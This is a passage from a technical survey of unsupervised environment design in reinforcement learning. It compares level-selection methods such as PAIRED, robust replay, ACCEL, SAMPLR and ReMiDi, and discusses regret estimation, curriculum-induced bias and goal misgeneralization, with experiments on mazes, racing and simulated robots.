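The performance of the domain randomisation baseline depends heavily on how its random levels are generated. When Jiang, Dennis and colleagues raised the maximum number of blocks from 25 to 50, random mazes became complicated enough to teach most of the necessary skills. After 500 million steps, domain randomisation performed about as well as the replay methods on nearly all of the test mazes, and PAIRED did worse. The baseline that PAIRED had originally beaten used only 25 blocks. ACCEL's advantage is harder to explain this way, because its baseline used between 0 and 60 blocks.

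Robust replay and ACCEL agents learned to solve mazes roughly by following a wall, which helps explain their success in unfamiliar ones. After training on 15 × 15 grids, ACCEL agents solved 53% of random 51 × 51 mazes, compared with 25% for robust replay. ACCEL's success rate dropped to 8% in 101 × 101 mazes. Wall-following works in any maze whose walls are all connected, but in a room with scattered blocks it can lead an agent round the same block forever. Good results in corridor mazes therefore don't guarantee good results on mazes from the original generator.

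A car-racing experiment shows that PAIRED can also make an agent worse in ordinary situations. The adversary built increasingly simple tracks that suited the antagonist better than the protagonist. The protagonist ended up unable to drive even on the standard random tracks of the original game. On 20 copies of Formula 1 circuits, the average return was 19 for PAIRED, 341 for domain randomisation and 534 for robust replay.

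### The difficulty of estimating regret

The replay methods have no second agent, so they estimate regret from the training agent's own episodes. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used two estimates:

- **Positive value loss** is the original replay score with one change. It counts only the moments when the agent did better than the critic predicted:

  (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k ≥ t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k , 0 ).

- **Maximum Monte Carlo** takes R_max, the highest return that the agent has ever earned on the level, and subtracts the critic's predictions:

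  (1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) ).

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo can both miss hard levels. An agent usually does worse on a hard level than the critic predicted, which adds nothing to positive value loss. Maximum Monte Carlo works only if the agent has done well on the level at least once. These problems matter most when a few levels require an extra skill. For example, most random mazes with a locked door have another route to the goal, but in a few the agent has to find the key first.

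*Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay*, a 2021 workshop paper by Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues, proposed instead scoring levels by how much the agent's returns vary. Sampling for Learnability, described by Mead and colleagues, uses s(1 − s), where s is the agent's success rate on the level. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, but measuring s takes many more episodes than computing the other scores.

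Mead and colleagues' own estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, measures how far the expected total reward falls during an episode, from its highest point to a later one. The expected total at each point is the reward so far plus the critic's prediction of the reward still to come. A large drop suggests that the agent could have done better. It can also occur when the critic is too optimistic about an impossible level, so they set the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level.

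A simplified case shows how much the estimates can disagree. In it, each episode is a single step that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Score | Impossible, critic predicts 0 | Solved half the time, critic predicts 0.5 | Solvable but always failed, critic predicts 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original replay score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
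| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Maximised Negative Advantage | 0 | about 0.25 | 0 (about 0.8 before the check) |

The last column describes the kind of maze that Ruderman and colleagues searched for. This maze has the highest true regret, but only one of the five scores, the original replay score, would lead to its selection for training. That score would also be 0.8 for an impossible maze that the critic mistook for an easy one. Telling the two mazes apart requires information beyond the agent's own failed episodes, such as whether a second agent reaches the goal or, in a simple maze, whether a program finds a route.

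An agent may still learn to solve such a maze by practising on similar ones that it sometimes solves. ACCEL's small edits can produce these intermediate levels if they exist. As with the earlier maze search, a failure with no such neighbours could go undetected.

Mead and colleagues also returned to training a network to build levels, because random generation becomes less likely to produce useful levels as the environment grows. Their method, DEGen, builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, so it doesn't build parts the agent never sees. The network can receive a reward after each part, whereas PAIRED's adversary receives one only after the agents have played the finished maze. They report that DEGen combined with the new regret estimate consistently outperforms earlier methods, with the largest advantage in large environments.

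## Testing and correcting the bias of adversarially chosen levels

Choosing levels also changes how often the agent meets facts that it can't observe. Take the earlier example of a fork where the agent can't see which side has the reward, but suppose that it can choose only once. In 80% of random mazes the reward is on the left, so an agent that always turns left gets 0.8 on average. If an adversary picks mazes with the reward on each side equally often, every policy gets 0.5 in training, and the agent has no reason to prefer the left. An agent that guesses gets

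0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

on random mazes. One that has drifted into always turning right gets only 0.2.

A better estimate of regret would not help, because guessing is also the minimax regret policy here. Guessing has a regret of 0.5 on both kinds of maze, and any other policy has higher regret on one of them.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift and shows that it matters only for facts the agent can't work out from its observations so far. If a sign before the fork shows where the reward is, the best turn doesn't depend on how common left-hand mazes are, and the agent can learn it as long as it meets both kinds of maze in training.

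### Learning from selected levels with the true odds

The simplest remedy is to let the adversary choose the walls but draw the side of the reward from the true distribution. This works at the fork, but it prevents the adversary from choosing hidden conditions that the agent needs practice with. A driving agent that rarely encounters black ice may never learn to handle it. If the adversary adds more ice, the agent may learn to expect ice everywhere and drive too slowly on dry roads.

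Jiang and colleagues developed a method called SAMPLR, which keeps the adversary's levels but changes what the agent learns from them. At each step of a selected level, it does the following:

1. Calculate how likely each possible hidden fact is under the true distribution, given everything the agent has observed in the episode.
2. Draw the hidden facts from these probabilities and put them into a second simulator, set to the same physical state as the first.
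3. Carry out the agent's action in the second simulator.
4. Compute the learning target from the reward and next state that result there.

Suppose the adversary picks a maze with long corridors and the reward on the right. When the agent reaches the fork, SAMPLR redraws the side of the reward, placing it on the left 80% of the time. The agent learns that turning left is worth 0.8, and it still practices in long corridors. If the agent had passed a sign pointing right, the redrawn reward would always be on the right.

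Importance weights could also correct the odds, but they would reduce the influence of rare levels to that in random training, which defeats the purpose of selecting them. SAMPLR corrects only the odds of what the agent does not yet know. At equilibrium, the agent's decisions are close to the best possible, given the true odds, on every level that the true distribution can produce. Training on random levels guarantees only good average performance, which allows poor decisions on rare levels.

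SAMPLR needs the true distribution of the hidden facts, or an estimate of it, and a simulator that can be reset to any state. The selected levels must also cover everything the true distribution can produce.

### Experiments with fruit and black ice

In the first experiment, the agent had to cross up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit earned a reward in each level, and the agent could not tell which. In random levels, the apple was correct 70% of the time and gave a reward of 3, while the banana was correct 30% of the time and gave a reward of 10. Always choosing the apple gives an expected reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and always choosing the banana gives 0.3 × 10 = 3.

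Domain randomisation reached a return of only about 1, because the agent struggled to get through the rooms. Robust replay did even worse. The share of its levels where the apple was correct swung widely during training, and the better choice of fruit changed with it. When robust replay could select the rooms but had to draw the correct fruit at the true rate, the agent learned to choose the banana and got through more rooms. SAMPLR is equivalent to this simpler fix here, because the correct fruit affects only the final reward.

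The second experiment used a racing game with invisible ice, on which the car can neither brake nor accelerate. In training, about 6% of track tiles had ice on average, but the rate varied between tracks. SAMPLR estimated each track's rate by counting the icy tiles the car had already crossed. After 10 tiles, 4 of them icy, it would put the chance of ice on each remaining tile at (1 + 4) / (16 + 10), or about 19%. The table shows average returns on copies of Formula 1 circuits.

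| Ice on the track | Domain randomisation | Robust replay | Replay with ice at the true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Robust replay had the lowest return at every ice rate. It also gave the agent less ice than random training did, probably because returns on ice-free tracks are higher and so allow more regret. A regret-based adversary can therefore make a dangerous condition rarer in training.

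With ice at the training rate, SAMPLR's lead over domain randomisation is only about 1.5 standard errors. The extra practice on ice did no visible harm in ordinary conditions, and it helped most when ice was much more common than in training. But this test matched the training distribution only in its rate of ice, and its circuits were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The second simulator was also a perfect model of the first, so SAMPLR may do worse without one.

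### When regret can't fall any further

Hidden facts can also stop an agent from learning about other levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal at opposite ends. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. An agent that guesses gets 0 on average, so its regret is 1, and no policy can do better on both mazes.

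In the ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing the T-shaped mazes even after the agent has learned all it can from them. The agent could then fail in every ordinary maze and still have a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret would still be the 1 from the T-shaped mazes. The earlier bound on the failure rate p gives no useful information in this case.

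Beukman and colleagues tested this with a game in which one of 64 levers is correct. Pulling it earns 1, and pulling any other earns −1. The adversary decides whether the agent can see which lever is correct. If the answer is hidden, all rewards are ten times as large, so guessing earns about −9.7 on average, for a regret of 19.7. Regret is never above 2 when the answer is visible.

Given the exact regret of each level, robust replay trained the agent almost entirely on levels with a hidden answer. The agent succeeded about once in 64 attempts on those levels, which is the best possible rate, but it also failed on levels where the answer was visible.

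The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, first trains the agent on the levels with the highest regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise on those levels, and looks for the highest regret among levels the agent can tell apart from them. Repeating this process can improve the worst case on the remaining levels and never worsens it, while keeping the original guarantee. In the lever game, the agent learned to pull the correct lever whenever it was visible.

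ReMiDi also helped with four simulated robots. The adversary could either disturb a robot's motor commands as it walked or make it guess an arbitrary action. On undisturbed walking, the four-legged Ant scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with robust replay, and Walker2d scored 344 with ReMiDi and 126 with robust replay.

SAMPLR would not solve this problem because it can correct the odds only on levels that the agent plays, so the agent still wouldn't learn about ordinary mazes that have disappeared from training.

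Beukman and colleagues designed all these environments to produce the problem, and they note that it has seldom been serious in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that existing methods estimate regret poorly, so they don't settle on the levels with the highest true regret. More accurate estimates could therefore make learning more likely to stall. ReMiDi is hard to apply in general, because it requires determining whether a series of observations could have occurred on the earlier levels.

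### Rare levels that separate two goals

Concentrating on rare levels can be useful when they show that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. In CoinRun, for instance, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to run past it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied whether a regret-based adversary could have a similar effect when such levels are much rarer.

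They call a level distinguishing if an agent can do as well as possible at a substitute goal, such as reaching a corner, and still do badly at the intended one, such as finding cheese. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction a of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the substitute goal falls short of the best average return by at most a. If training stops once the agent is within ε of that best average, and a ≤ ε, this agent is a possible result. Their first theorem proves this and shows that the loss can be large if distinguishing levels become common after training, but it does not imply that training will produce such an agent.

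The second theorem shows that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution over the same levels, including distributions where nearly all levels are distinguishing. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal on every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and the agent's regret is at most ε on each level.

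The guarantee is weaker if the agent observes only part of the level, because the possible loss grows by the unavoidable regret in the worst case minus the unavoidable regret on the new distribution. With the T-shaped mazes, this difference can be as large as 1, so there is no guarantee for the ordinary mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a mouse in three kinds of maze:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The cheese is usually in the top left corner, and distinguishing levels put it elsewhere.
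- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and distinguishing levels separate the two.
- **Keys and chests.** Most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, but distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested each agent on distinguishing levels alone. Domain randomisation needed about 10% in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, robust replay and ACCEL worked at 1%, and some versions worked at lower shares.

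The most successful version was ACCEL with a program that calculated the best possible return on each level. It did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. It found these few levels, made edited copies of them and greatly increased their share of training.

Regret-based training still failed in some cases. Robust replay did badly when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because its generator seldom produced any. When there were none, ACCEL also failed in the main experiments, because its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL could still succeed in that case if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

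Poor regret estimates caused another failure. Without the program, the adversary had to estimate regret from the best return the agent had ever achieved on a level. In the key task, distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance and the adversary underestimated regret on them. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomisation. It may have added to the problem by making more levels like the wrong ones it had selected.

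Solving such rare levels hardly changes the failure rate on the training distribution, so the benefit appears only when those levels become more common. The method also relies on the reward being correct on these levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

### Scores that favour solved levels

Estimated regret also leads to a poor choice of levels outside the key task. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined the problem with a simulated robot that uses laser distance readings to navigate cluttered rooms. They collected 2,500 levels on which the robot's success rate s was spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compared s with the scores used to select levels.

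If success on a solvable level earns 1 and the success rate is s, true regret is 1 − s, so an estimate of regret should fall as s rises. The maximum Monte Carlo estimate instead rose slightly with s. It did not correlate with learnability, s(1 − s), and positive value loss correlated with learnability only weakly.

The levels that the methods had stored for training show the consequence.

| Method | Average success rate | Average learnability (at most 0.25) |
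|---|---|---|
| Replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Replay, Maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, Maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The first four methods therefore spent much of their training on levels that the agent could already solve. Mead and colleagues explain that scores that depend on the agent doing well at some point help exclude impossible levels, but also favour levels that the agent usually solves.

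Sampling for Learnability, introduced by Rutherford and colleagues, measures the success rate directly. By default, it runs the agent on 5,000 random levels every 50 updates and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. In some environments, the agent trained only on the selected levels.

The researchers also tried selecting by 1 − s among levels known to be solvable, which is close to selecting by true regret. This worked about as well as selecting by learnability, so the other methods did poorly because they estimated regret badly, not because regret is a bad criterion. When unsolvable levels were allowed, selecting by 1 − s favored them and training went badly.

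*Dreaming in Code* uses the learnability score in a 2026 curriculum method. But hidden facts are still a problem for this score. An agent that guesses in the T-shaped mazes succeeds half the time, so these mazes get the highest possible score even though the agent has nothing left to learn there.

### Success on the worst random levels

Rutherford and colleagues also proposed a test that shows how an agent does on the hardest levels in a random sample. They call it the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, of success:

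1. Draw 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Run the agent 10 times on each level and find the α% with the lowest success rates.
3. Run the agent again on those levels and report its average success rate.

As in the earlier maze search, the second run corrects for levels that look hard only through bad luck. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 levels where the agent succeeds exactly half the time. After four runs on each, the worst quarter has an average measured success rate of only 0.19.

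At α = 100%, the measure is the average success rate on solvable random levels. At smaller values, it is the average success rate on the agent's worst α of those levels. For example, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time on its worst 1% of levels fails on them 60% of the time, which adds 0.6 percentage points to its overall failure rate.

With a single robot, all the training methods had similar average success rates on random levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels over a wide range of α. In MiniGrid, Sampling for Learnability was significantly better on the worst random mazes, although most methods did about equally well on hand-designed ones.

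Domain randomisation was a strong baseline. When four robots shared a room, Sampling for Learnability outperformed it, but replay and ACCEL did not. In MiniGrid mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, all the methods performed similarly, even on the worst levels.

### Walking robots on random terrain

Gilewicz and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing training levels on five simulated four-legged robots, training each combination five times. Eight settings, such as slope, stair height and gap width, define a level. Uniform domain randomisation draws each setting from its full range. The main random test draws levels the same way, then moves every setting three quarters of the way towards flat ground.

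The table shows each method's percentage success rate on this random test, then on types of terrain that no method had trained on. The terrain curriculum has no adversary and moves a robot to harder ground when the robot succeeds often enough. The learnability method here is robust replay with a different score.

| Training | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random levels | 85 / 53 | 35 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 21 / 22 | 15 / 10 |
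| Easy random levels | 90 / 55 | 62 / 39 | 33 / 24 | 60 / 28 | 14 / 8 |
| Terrain curriculum | 88 / 59 | 62 / 46 | 34 / 28 | 60 / 43 | 17 / 12 |
| Robust replay | 87 / 55 | 46 / 38 | 24 / 24 | 34 / 37 | 14 / 10 |
| Replay by learnability | 86 / 56 | 45 / 41 | 22 / 25 | 31 / 45 | 17 / 15 |
| ACCEL | 91 / 58 | 54 / 45 | 28 / 33 | 55 / 38 | 17 / 17 |
| PAIRED | 82 / 50 | 29 / 37 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 27 | 18 / 15 |

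Robust replay and uniform domain randomisation draw levels from the same generator, so comparing them shows the effect of selection. Replay raised success on the random test from 35% to 46% on Go1 and from 21% to 34% on Barkour. It did not significantly improve success on the other three robots.

ACCEL starts from easy levels, so training on easy random levels alone is a fairer baseline. That baseline did better than ACCEL on the random test for Go1, Go2 and Barkour, about the same on W01-TEK and slightly worse on Spot. ACCEL did better on the unfamiliar terrain for all five robots. Its advantage over uniform domain randomisation on random levels may therefore come largely from the easy start, while selecting and editing levels helped more with unfamiliar terrain.

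The main random test also favours methods that train on easy levels. In its levels, all eight settings fall within a quarter of their full range, which happens about once in 65,536 (4⁸) levels under uniform training. Go1 trained on about 100,000 levels, so uniform training would have included only one or two this easy. Uniform training can generate the test levels, but they are far from a representative sample of its training distribution.

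Gilewicz and colleagues also tested the robots at full difficulty, the same distribution used in uniform training. Uniform training was still significantly worse than the best method on every robot. The terrain curriculum had the highest success rate on W01-TEK and Go1, at 43.5% and 19.1%, and no method exceeded 5% on the other three. Many of these levels were probably too hard to learn from at first, so an agent could do better on the full distribution by practising on easier levels.

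On every robot except Spot, the methods that did best on the main random test also did best on its hardest quarter of levels, so their better averages did not come with worse results on the hardest levels. But all these robots still failed often, so the results provide little evidence about rare failures. Go1 and Barkour were also still improving when training ended.
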